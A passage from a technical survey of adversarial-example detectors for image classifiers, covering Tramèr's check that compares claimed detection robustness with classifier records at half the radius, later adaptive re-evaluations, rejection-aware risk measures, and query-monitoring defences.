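- The other alarm scores 68 per cent of adversarial inputs above every clean input and spreads the remaining 32 per cent evenly among the highest-scoring 32 per cent of clean inputs. Raising the threshold within this overlap removes false positives but adds equally many misses, so the two rates always add up to at least 32 per cent. With the same classifier, the formula gives only 63 per cent.

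These are the two extremes for an AUC of 0.95. The range is narrower for higher AUCs, and at 0.99 the lowest possible sum of the two rates is between 1 and 14 per cent. Tramèr left out defences that report only an AUC because he could not derive a useful bound from it.

### The survey of 14 detectors

The 14 detectors use many different signals. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (*The Odds are Odd*, 2019) add random noise to an image and test whether the network's scores shift towards another class. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, 2021) look for unusual patterns in the network's internal layers. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma use a classifier built on a model of how images of each class arise, and reject images with unusual class probabilities. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde train a separate detector for each class. The survey also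 covers Grosse and colleagues' extra class for adversarial inputs, and detectors by Miller, Wang and Kesidis, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and by Jha and colleagues.

The halved radii are often unusual, such as 1.45, so Tramèr attacked existing adversarially trained classifiers himself. For CIFAR-10 he used classifiers that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without external data, and for ImageNet, classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019. The table shows nine of his 16 comparisons. All accuracies are percentages, and those for detectors are minimum values.

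| Detector | Dataset and distance | Radius | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's robust accuracy at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| Yin, Kolouri and Rohde | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| Miller, Wang and Kesidis | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
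| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30 | 55 |

The 14 detectors give 16 comparisons because two of them appear in the survey on two datasets each. The detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues passed, and the other 12 failed. Three of the failures are less telling because the detectors exceeded the classifier by less than ten points, and better training might have produced the classifiers they imply. One of these, by Yu and colleagues, had 7 per cent against 5 on ImageNet. But most of the gaps are larger than ten points, and several exceed 40.

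None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr compares this with a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for supposed mathematical breakthroughs: the method seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps even false, but the authors never mention it.

Tramèr chose the detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so the share that failed may differ among detection papers in general.

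#### A surprising claim on CIFAR-10

Miller, Wang and Kesidis's results imply a robust accuracy with detection of 75 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which is enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 13 steps out of 255. If so, Theorem 4 implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 75 per cent at a radius of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr found had a robust accuracy of 30 per cent at that radius, so the implied classifier would correctly classify two and a half times as many images.

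#### A test with a partly informed attacker

Raghuram and colleagues published more recent results, with an attack designed for their type of detector. Their network labels 95 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an ℓ2 radius of 4.0, the detector misses at most 19 per cent of adversarial images and flags at most 20 per cent of clean ones. The robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least

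100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56 per cent

At the halved radius of 2.0, Tramèr knew of no classifier with more than 10 per cent.

Raghuram and colleagues partly summarise their results with a partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 20 per cent. Unlike a full AUC, this figure is easy to convert into a maximum share of attacks missed at that limit. The share of attacks that an alarm catches never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so the average share up to the limit can't exceed the share at the limit. If an alarm catches 81 per cent of attacks on average over false-positive rates from 0 to 20 per cent, it misses at most 19 per cent at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent.

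Their attacker knows everything about the network but only part of the detector, and may not know, for example, the threshold or which layers the detector examines. This test is weaker than an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr thinks the attack is very unlikely to come close to the worst case.

The comparison isn't exact on data either. Raghuram and colleagues trained the network on the standard training images, then fitted the detector on four-fifths of the test images and measured it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The detector therefore drew on the 50,000 training images plus 8,000 labelled images that Rebuffi and colleagues' classifier did not have. Having 16 per cent more data is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 points.

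#### An impossible claim on MNIST

On MNIST, at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9, the same detector misses at most 5 per cent of attacks and flags at most 20 per cent of clean images, which gives a robust accuracy of about 74 per cent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attacker with this radius can change every pixel by nearly a third of the range from black to white.

Tramèr points out that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. So for a typical image, the attacker can substitute a real image of another digit. The separation requirement implies that no detector is robust on both images.

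A robust accuracy of 74 per cent would be possible only if the other 26 per cent of images included at least one image from every such pair, which is not credible when the radius is so far above the average distance. Miller, Wang and Kesidis's claim would require an unknown but conceivable classifier, but the distances between images are enough to reject this claim without a classification record.

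#### Weak classifiers at large radii

Some of the survey's figures for classifiers are too low to serve as records. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 10 per cent at every radius. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at a radius of 2.0 has the same robust accuracy. On MNIST, always answering with the most common digit would beat the 0 per cent in the table.

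Classifiers do best near the perturbation sizes used in their training, and few people train them for such large perturbations. A classifier trained for an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 might well do better than 10 per cent. Part of the 46-point gap for Raghuram and colleagues may therefore reflect a lack of research at that radius. It would be fairer to train a classifier for the halved radius before calling a claim a breakthrough.

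The comparison may also understate the gaps, because Tramèr measured the classifiers' accuracies with particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

### Two claims that passed

Jha and colleagues' detector passed the check because the robustness claimed for it was modest. Its converted robust accuracy on ImageNet is 30 per cent at 2/255. A known classifier reached 55 per cent at 1/255, and by Theorem 5 it can be turned into a slow detector with 55 per cent at 2/255. Even if the claim is right, the new detector could improve on that slow detector only in speed or in accuracy on clean images.

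The result for Roth and colleagues depends on which of their tests one converts. They tested their detector on several networks, first with a fixed attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and then with an attack that accounted for the added noise. The table shows the formula applied to their results for two of the networks. All figures are percentages.

| Network and attack | Clean images flagged | Attacks missed | Classifier's clean error | Robust accuracy with detection |
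|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, fixed attack | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 95.1 |
| Wide residual network, defence-aware attack | 4.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 | 63.1 |
| Seven-layer network, fixed attack | 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 88.0 |
| Seven-layer network, defence-aware attack | 2.8 | 24.5 | 6.2 | 66.5 |

Tramèr's figure of 66 per cent matches the seven-layer network under the defence-aware attack. That figure passes the check because the best classifier at 4/255 had reached 79 per cent. Both networks would have failed the check under the fixed attack, which produced Roth and colleagues' main results, so a reader who converted those results would have become suspicious.

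Their paper also makes a claim about classification. They used the way the scores shift under noise to guess the original class, and reported the right label for 92.7 per cent of images under the fixed attack at 8/255, compared with 55.2 per cent for their adversarially trained network. Under the defence-aware attack, their method fell to 56.0 per cent, losing nearly all of its lead over adversarial training.

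#### The detector failed later tests

Two groups then found attacks that defeated the detector. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested it on a different network at 8/255. The detector caught at most 2.2 per cent of attacks while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of clean images.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the wide residual network version, for which Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4 per cent. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images. This version's robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 is therefore essentially zero.

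A claim of 66 per cent passed the check although the detector had almost no robustness. Passing is no evidence that a detector works, because the check only tests whether a claim is too high for current classifiers, and a false claim can be low enough to pass.

In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on images from their own attack, and it caught 62.7 per cent of attacks of that kind at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Their network mislabelled 7.3 per cent of clean images, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 50 per cent, well below the 79 per cent for classifiers at 4/255. An attacker who targeted the new detector reduced its detection rate to 1.7 per cent. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector still caught only 2.9 per cent.

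### The record of re-evaluations

By the time Tramèr published his survey, researchers had attacked at least seven of the 14 detectors with methods designed for them. The results overturned most of the developers' claims, although some tests used a different dataset or distance from the claims in the survey.

Apart from Roth and colleagues' detector, the clearest case is Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's, whose results imply a robust accuracy of 80 per cent at 26/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found an attack that beat the classifier and detector together on every image at only 8/255. Any change of up to 8/255 is also within 26/255, so the robust accuracy at the larger radius is zero too. The survey's check would have flagged the implied 80 per cent, which exceeds the classifier's accuracy by 36 points.

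The outcome was less extreme for the detector of Yin, Kolouri and Rohde. Tramèr and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy at a 5 per cent false-positive rate fell from 30 to 11 per cent for one version and from 55 to 37 per cent for the other. They doubted that a better attack would lower accuracy much further, because the detector is simple and standard tests revealed no hidden weakness.

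The ℓ∞ claim of 55 per cent would have passed the check, since classifiers had reached 79 per cent at 4/255, but it was still 18 points too high. The claim in Tramèr's survey is for the same defence under the ℓ2 distance, and it failed the check by 24 points. A defence can therefore look plausible under one distance and suspicious under another.

#### Detectors from 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection schemes, which they tested against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their developers had reported even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker had full knowledge, five schemes added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

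Grosse and colleagues' results for their extra class show how misleading a test against a fixed attack can be. On MNIST, their network caught 98.5 per cent of images made by an attacker who did not know about the defence. Against an informed attacker, it failed on every image, and the average ℓ2 change the attack needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. These are ℓ2 distances, so they do not directly test the survey's claim of 98 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5.

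#### Defences from 2018 to 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and circumvented seven. One of them was a detector by Ma and colleagues. Tramèr's survey also includes this detector, with a robust accuracy of at least 99 per cent on MNIST. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the 2018 results, which show 5 per cent accuracy for this defence on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

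After these failures, developers began to test their own defences more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then studied 13 recent defences, including four detectors that also appear in Tramèr's later survey, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

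A developer's own adaptive evaluation is weaker evidence than it appears, because developers have often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked against all 13 defences, and concluded that a good evaluation has to start from the particular defence.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences from papers at leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and left out close variants. They did not choose defences by whether the attacks succeeded, so the result is still striking. But the sample was not random, so the result does not give the failure rate for all published defences.

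This history also provides little evidence of how well Tramèr's check separates sound claims from unsound ones. Of the seven detectors above with known re-evaluations, six failed the check and one passed, but the attacks exposed serious weaknesses in all seven. When almost every defence fails a serious test, a prediction of failure will usually be right. The check is useful because a reviewer can do it in a few minutes from a paper's own figures, before anyone has designed an attack.

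More recent work gives no reason to be less sceptical. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and successful attacks. It concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both text and images.

### Repeating the check with newer classifiers

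Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, and each improvement raises the accuracy that researchers can plausibly claim for a detector. Under the ℓ∞ distance, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and AdvXL has 71 per cent at 4/255 on ImageNet.

Neither radius matches the halved radii in the survey, but a result at one radius still limits the accuracy at others. A larger radius gives the attacker more options, so a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. If the best known classifier has about 74 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, no known classifier has more than that at 10/255. A classifier with 71 per cent at 4/255 should have at least about that much at 1/255.

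The table applies these limits to four of the old claims, including one by Lee and colleagues and one by Ma and Liu. All accuracies are percentages.

| Detection claim | Half the radius | Classifier in Tramèr's survey | Newer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10: 81 at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59 | at most 74 |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, CIFAR-10: 80 at 26/255 | 13/255 | 44 | at most 74 |
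| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet: 76 at 10/255 | 5/255 | 30 | at most 71 |
| Ma and Liu, ImageNet: 68 at 2/255 | 1/255 | 55 | at least 71 |

The claims of Lee and colleagues, of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, and of Hendrycks and Gimpel still fail. The table gives only the smallest possible gap for each, and the true gaps are probably much larger, especially at 13/255, because robust accuracy usually falls quickly as the radius grows.

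Ma and Liu's claim of 68 per cent on ImageNet now passes the check against classification records, although their detector has not changed. The same claim can look like a breakthrough one year and ordinary a few years later. A reader should use the classifiers available when a paper appeared to judge whether its claim was credible then. The reader needs current classifiers and an adaptive evaluation to judge whether the detector is worth using now.

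#### Matching the training data

AdvXL is a fair comparison for Ma and Liu's detector only if the two were trained on similar data. A detector trained only on the standard ImageNet images should be compared with the best classifier trained on the same images. AdvXL reached 68 per cent at 1/255, but it was trained on far more data, so its result does not show that the standard images are enough to reach that figure.

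A similar question arises for CIFAR-10, because Bartoldson and colleagues used synthetic images to train their classifier. Someone checking a detector trained only on the original images has to decide whether to count classifiers trained with such data. Excluding them lowers the record and makes more claims look suspicious. The two CIFAR-10 claims in the table fail the check either way.

#### Matching the distance

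Seven of the 16 comparisons in the survey use the ℓ2 distance, and the newer ℓ∞ results cannot replace a test of classifiers at the matching ℓ2 radius. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' claim on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 56 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 9/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.96, so this classifier would have at least 56 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 9/255.

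That would have been unremarkable in 2021. In the survey, the best CIFAR-10 classifier scores 59 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 10/255, a slightly harder test. But an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 can also concentrate the change on a few parts of the image, and the known classifiers do badly against such attacks. Checking only the ℓ∞ record would miss the 46-point gap that appears under ℓ2, the correct distance for this comparison.

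#### Radii without a published record

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 entries at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. These results can be compared directly with detection claims at twice those radii, 16/255 and 1.0. Many detection papers make claims at 8/255. Checking those claims requires a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, and RobustBench has no separate list for that radius.

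The 8/255 result gives only a minimum for the best accuracy at 4/255. A detector claimed to reach 70 per cent at 8/255 passes this check without further work, because known classifiers already reach about 74 per cent at the full 8/255. For a claim of 90 per cent, the minimum is not enough to decide, so the reader has to attack the strongest available classifiers at 4/255, as Tramèr did, or train one for that radius.

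## Designing defences that may reject an input

Being able to reject inputs can at most double the radius at which a defence keeps a given robust accuracy. A designer can aim for as much of that doubling as possible or for speed. The construction that gives the full doubling searches a whole region around every input, while a trained detector might give similar protection in one pass through a network.

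The natural baseline for a new detector is a strong robust classifier that rejects inputs near its decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. The detector has to be more accurate or faster than this baseline to be worth using.

### Rejecting near the decision boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested the baseline on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained a classifier adversarially and rejected every input within a chosen distance of its decision boundary. Computing the exact distance to a deep network's boundary is infeasible, so their defence runs a gradient attack on each image and rejects the image if the attack changes its label within the chosen distance.

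They also trained detectors with CARL, a method that gives a network an extra class for rejection. On a perturbed image, CARL's training loss is low if the network chooses the true class or the reject class. A weight λ sets how much perturbed images count compared with clean ones. The table's last column gives the share of images for which an attack produced a wrong label that the defence accepted. All figures are percentages.

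| Defence | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean images rejected | Clean images mislabelled | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without rejection | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Baseline, threshold 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| Baseline, threshold 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

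With an exact search, the 4/255 threshold would make the baseline robust at 8/255 on every clean image it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy with detection would be 62.9 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the classifier that never rejects. With a gradient attack, which can miss a nearby boundary, the figure could be anywhere between 40.7 and 62.9 per cent, because the measured rates do not show how many of the successful attacks start from images that the baseline already rejects when clean.

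The 8/255 threshold cuts successful attacks to 11.7 per cent but rejects nearly half of all clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection cannot exceed 49.7 per cent, about the same as the robust accuracy without rejection. A threshold above half the radius therefore makes sense only if wrong answers are much worse than refusals.

At similar rates of successful attack, CARL correctly labels 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points more of the clean images than the baseline. Its larger benefit is speed, because it does not have to attack each input before answering. The baseline's figures may also be too favourable, because Laidlaw and Feizi report only a 100-step gradient attack on it, whereas they attacked CARL in six ways designed for networks with a reject class.

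A single threshold for all inputs is probably not the best choice. For inputs that are single numbers, Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition for the best rejection region at a fixed clean risk. Widening the region slightly at any edge must prevent the same number of successful attacks per extra clean input rejected. Otherwise, the designer could improve the region by widening it where that rate is higher and narrowing it where the rate is lower. A learned reject class can adapt to the data in this way, which Laidlaw and Feizi suggest is one reason for CARL's advantage.

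### Rejections that an attacker can force

Robust risk with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed input as an error, however small the perturbation. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, show that this can be misleading. They tested CCAT, a method published in 2020 that trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed images and rejects images on which its confidence is low. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50 per cent and rejected only 1.82 per cent of clean images. But for 99.30 per cent of the test images, it rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02.

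A change of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white. An attacker limited to such changes could get almost every digit rejected, denying service to users without causing any misclassifications. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to set the speed. If people have to handle every rejected input, an attacker can also overload them.

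Some rejections are unavoidable. Suppose two clean inputs from different classes are a distance D apart, under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, and a detector is robust on both at radius ε. If an attacker moves the first input a distance of D − ε towards the second, it comes within ε of the second, so the detector cannot accept it with the first input's label and must reject it. At a larger ε, a smaller change can therefore force a rejection. For example, with classes at 0 and 1 on the real line, a detector robust at radius 0.8 must reject some inputs that have moved by 0.2, and a detector robust at radius 0.95 must reject some that have moved by 0.05.

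### Charging for rejection by the size of the change

Chen and colleagues replace the zero cost with a rejection loss c(r), the cost of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by r. It lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with r, because a small change usually leaves an input that the defence could have classified. They use two forms:

- The step loss is 1 for r up to α₀ε and 0 beyond it.
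- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, where a larger t makes the cost fall faster.

At a radius of 8/255, rejecting an input perturbed by 2/255 incurs a loss of 0.75 under a ramp with t = 1 and about 0.32 with t = 4. Under a step loss with α₀ = 0.25, the loss is 1.

The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong label, c(r) for a rejection and 0 for a correct label. For each input, the attacker chooses the perturbation within ε that maximises this loss. The total robust loss is the average of these maximum losses over all inputs.

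Designers often don't know what a rejection will cost the eventual user. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve, based on the risk

R_rej^ε(f, α) = E[ 1{ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within αε of x, or f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x″ within ε of x } ]

The detector must give the right label to any input within a distance αε of the clean input, and a rejection there counts as an error. Between αε and ε, it may either give the right label or reject. The resulting risk is robust risk with detection when α = 0, and ordinary robust risk with every rejection counted as an error when α = 1. The robustness curve plots one minus this risk for α from 0 to 1.

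The total robust loss follows from the curve. Under a step loss, it is simply R_rej^ε(f, α₀). Under a ramp loss, it is a weighted average:

t ∫₀¹ R_rej^ε(f, α) (1 − α)^{t−1} dα

For t = 1 all values of α count equally, and for larger t the small values count more.

### How much radius is left

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues extends the classifier-to-detector reduction to this risk. Let f_δ be the detector that rejects every input within δε of classifier g's decision boundary and otherwise gives g's label. Then

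R_rej^ε(f_δ, α) ≤ R_adv^{ε′}(g), with ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

The two terms correspond to the two ways in which f_δ can fail on a clean input x with label y:

- **It rejects an input within αε of x.** Then g gives two different labels within δε of that input, and at least one of them is wrong. So g makes an error within (α + δ)ε of x.
- **It accepts a wrong label at some x″ within ε of x.** By the earlier argument for a shorter search, g then makes an error within (1 − δ)ε of x.

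Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number.

A larger δ raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best choice makes them equal:

α + δ = 1 − δ, which gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2

The detector's radius is then 2/(1 + α) times the radius at which g must be robust. The table shows the result for ε = 8/255.

| α | Changes that must not cause a rejection | Distance from the boundary at which f_δ rejects | Radius at which g must be robust | Radius advantage |
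|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4/255 | 4/255 | 2 |
| 0.25 | Up to 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | Up to 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 | 1.33 |
| 1 | Up to 8/255 | 0 | 8/255 | 1 |

No construction could increase this advantage in general. A modified version of the detector-to-classifier reduction shows this for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Suppose a detector meets the requirement for α on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x to x̂, a distance of at most (1 + α)ε/2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches only within (1 − α)ε/2 of it. That region includes a point within αε of x, which the detector must accept, and lies entirely within ε of x, so any label the search finds is right. The example Chen and colleagues use to call their bound tight does not test the radius, because its classifier already mislabels clean inputs.

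The best possible detector for a given α is therefore exactly as good as the best classifier at (1 + α)ε/2. This also changes the plausibility check for papers that report a robustness curve, since a claim at 8/255 with α = 0.5 should be compared with classifiers at 6/255 instead of 4/255.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Chen and colleagues turned f_δ into a practical defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). Like the baseline of Laidlaw and Feizi, it attacks each incoming image and rejects it if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten gradient steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. This requires ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes to compare the labels. They chose the radius so that CPR would reject about 5 per cent of the clean validation images that the network labels correctly.

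Each defence was tested with two kinds of attack. An inner attack searches for an image within αε that the defence rejects, and an outer attack searches for an image within ε that the defence accepts and misclassifies. Both kinds included attacks adapted to the defence's rejection rule. The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

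| Defence | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES without rejection | 0.0 | 48.7 | 15.2 |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 9.6 | 50.0 | 15.1 |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 |
| Rejector of Pang and colleagues | 12.1 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| CCAT | 9.1 | 27.7 | 8.8 |

CPR adds 8.4 points at 8/255, while rejecting low-confidence inputs adds 1.3 points at the same rate of clean-image rejection. CPR falls well short of doubling the radius because it searches only a small distance. By the theorem, a search of 1.4/255 lets a classifier robust at 6.6/255 serve as a detector at 8/255. A search of 4/255 would give the full doubling, but that threshold rejected 30 per cent of clean images in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests.

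The networks were small, and 57.1 per cent was below the roughly 67 per cent that the best classifiers of the time reached at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. The experiments measured what CPR adds to the networks tested, so they do not show how much it would add to the strongest ones.

On MNIST the effect was much larger. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 84.7 per cent at 0.3, the radius used in its training, and 0 at 0.4. CPR raised the accuracy at 0.4 to 90.4 per cent. CPR's search radius was 0.1, so the network itself only had to be robust at 0.3. When rejecting an input changed by up to 0.02 counted as an error, CPR's accuracy was still 90.3 per cent, whereas CCAT's fell from 75.5 to 0.6. Robustness at 0.4 therefore did not require rejecting inputs with tiny changes, as CCAT did.

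CPR does not stop an attacker from forcing rejections with larger changes. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, TRADES labelled 89.3 per cent of images correctly under attack. With CPR, and with every rejection counted as an error, the figure was at most 0.4 per cent. This can happen because, under the theorem at α = 1, the network would have to be robust at a radius of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, where it had no robustness.

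The choice of rejection loss can therefore change the ranking of defences. At 0.3 under a ramp loss with t = 2, CPR had a total robust loss of at least 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with low-confidence rejection. CPR was better under step losses that penalise rejection only for small changes to the input.

### Selective classifiers from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often treats this problem as selective classification. A selective classifier gives each input an uncertainty score and rejects inputs whose scores are above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the scores are good, removes mostly wrong answers.

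*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training methods as selective classifiers, using the same networks, training images and attack radius for each. It also proposes a method, EV-AT. An EV-AT network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds one to each amount, and divides by the total to get probabilities. When there is little evidence for any class, the probabilities are nearly equal and the uncertainty score is high. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that changes the evidence most, and the loss penalises that change.

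The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, with basic data augmentation. The last column gives the AUGRC, the share of all images that a classifier accepts and mislabels, averaged over coverage levels from 0 to 100 per cent. A lower AUGRC is better. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (2018) | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 |
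| TRADES-AWP (2020) | 84.9 | 55.9 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT (2024) | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 |
| TRADES-EMFF (2025) | 85.0 | 50.4 | 14.0 |
| EV-AT (2026) | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

Higher robust accuracy does not always come with better uncertainty scores. IKL-AT is the most accurate under attack, but EV-AT accepts fewer wrong answers on average. TRADES-EMFF, which models uncertainty explicitly, has the worst AUGRC of the five methods.

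These methods still have to reject many attacked images to keep errors low. In a test with another type of data augmentation, Sournac and colleagues measured how many attacked images each method could accept with a 5 per cent error rate among the accepted images. TRADES-AWP could accept 26 per cent, IKL-AT 23 per cent and TRADES-EMFF 18 per cent. EV-AT could accept more than any of these three.

None of these figures measures robust accuracy with detection. The main tests use AutoAttack and a standard gradient attack, which try to change the label but not to lower the uncertainty score. An attacker who did both could get more wrong labels past the threshold. Tests on CIFAR-10 showed the same gap for TRADES with CPR, which scored 61.5 per cent under AutoAttack but 57.2 per cent under an attack that also accounted for the rejection rule.

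### What a detection paper should report

These results suggest what a paper needs to report for readers to judge a new detector:

- **The setting.** The paper should give everything the plausibility check needs, and compare the detector with the best classifier at the matching smaller radius.
- **Clean performance.** It should give the shares of clean images that the detector labels correctly, mislabels and rejects, at the threshold used under attack. Accuracy on accepted images alone hides the rejections.
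- **Joint robust accuracy.** Researchers should count failures image by image. Separate rates for rejections and successful attacks left the baseline of Laidlaw and Feizi with a possible range of 22 points.
- **The robustness curve.** Measuring it takes an attack that tries to force rejections as well as one that tries to get wrong labels accepted.
- **Attacks adapted to the rejection rule.** On SVHN at 16/255, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 62.3 per cent under the attack from its original evaluation, and 9.1 per cent under a stronger attack by Chen and colleagues.
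- **Two comparisons on the same network.** One is the network without rejection. The other is the network with rejection near its decision boundary, at the same rate of clean rejections.
- **Computation and sample size.** The paper should give the running time per input, the number of test images and the number of training runs. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images and ran each experiment once. Sampling error alone puts a margin of about three points either way on their 57.1 per cent.

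### Defences that watch a sequence of queries

Some defences look at more than one input. An attacker who can only send images to an online service and read its answers usually has to try many slightly different versions of an image before one works. The service can keep a record of recent queries and block an account that sends many near-copies of the same image.

Tramèr's theorems do not cover query monitoring. They assume that a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, but a monitor's answer also depends on earlier queries. The detector-to-classifier reduction would not work through a monitored service, because its search sends many neighbouring inputs and would set off the monitor. The theorems also leave out defences that label a batch of test inputs together, because an input's label can then depend on the rest of the batch.

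A monitor makes damaging perturbations harder to find but does not remove them, so it does not lower robust risk with detection. Attackers who have a copy of the network can search for a perturbation on their own computers and send only the finished image. The monitor then receives one ordinary query, and the system is only as robust as its detector for single inputs. Attackers without a copy may be able to train a substitute network and hope that the same perturbation fools both, or spread their queries over many accounts.

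Monitoring can also block honest users, since consecutive video frames and repeated photographs of one object are near-copies too. A paper on query monitoring should report how often the monitor blocks ordinary traffic, how many queries an attack needs with and without it, and whether the attacker can use several accounts or a substitute network. The paper should report the underlying detector's robustness separately, because the plausibility check still applies to that figure.

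## Settings in which rejecting inputs gives a larger advantage

The limit of a doubled radius applies to a detector that does not change once the attack begins and must assign the original's label to any input it accepts. Several research groups have relaxed one or both of these conditions. Some use transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before labelling any of them. A website that checks a whole day's uploads overnight could work this way.

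### Arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on the size of the change. Their setting has four stages:

1. The learner receives n training inputs from a distribution P. An unknown rule from a known class of classifiers has labelled them. The learner trains a classifier h that fits them all.
2. Another n clean inputs arrive from P as the test batch.
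3. An attacker who knows the rule, h and the learner's program replaces any number of them with anything.
4. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels, decides which inputs to reject, and labels the rest with h.

An accepted input is an error if h's label differs from the one the rule gives to that input.

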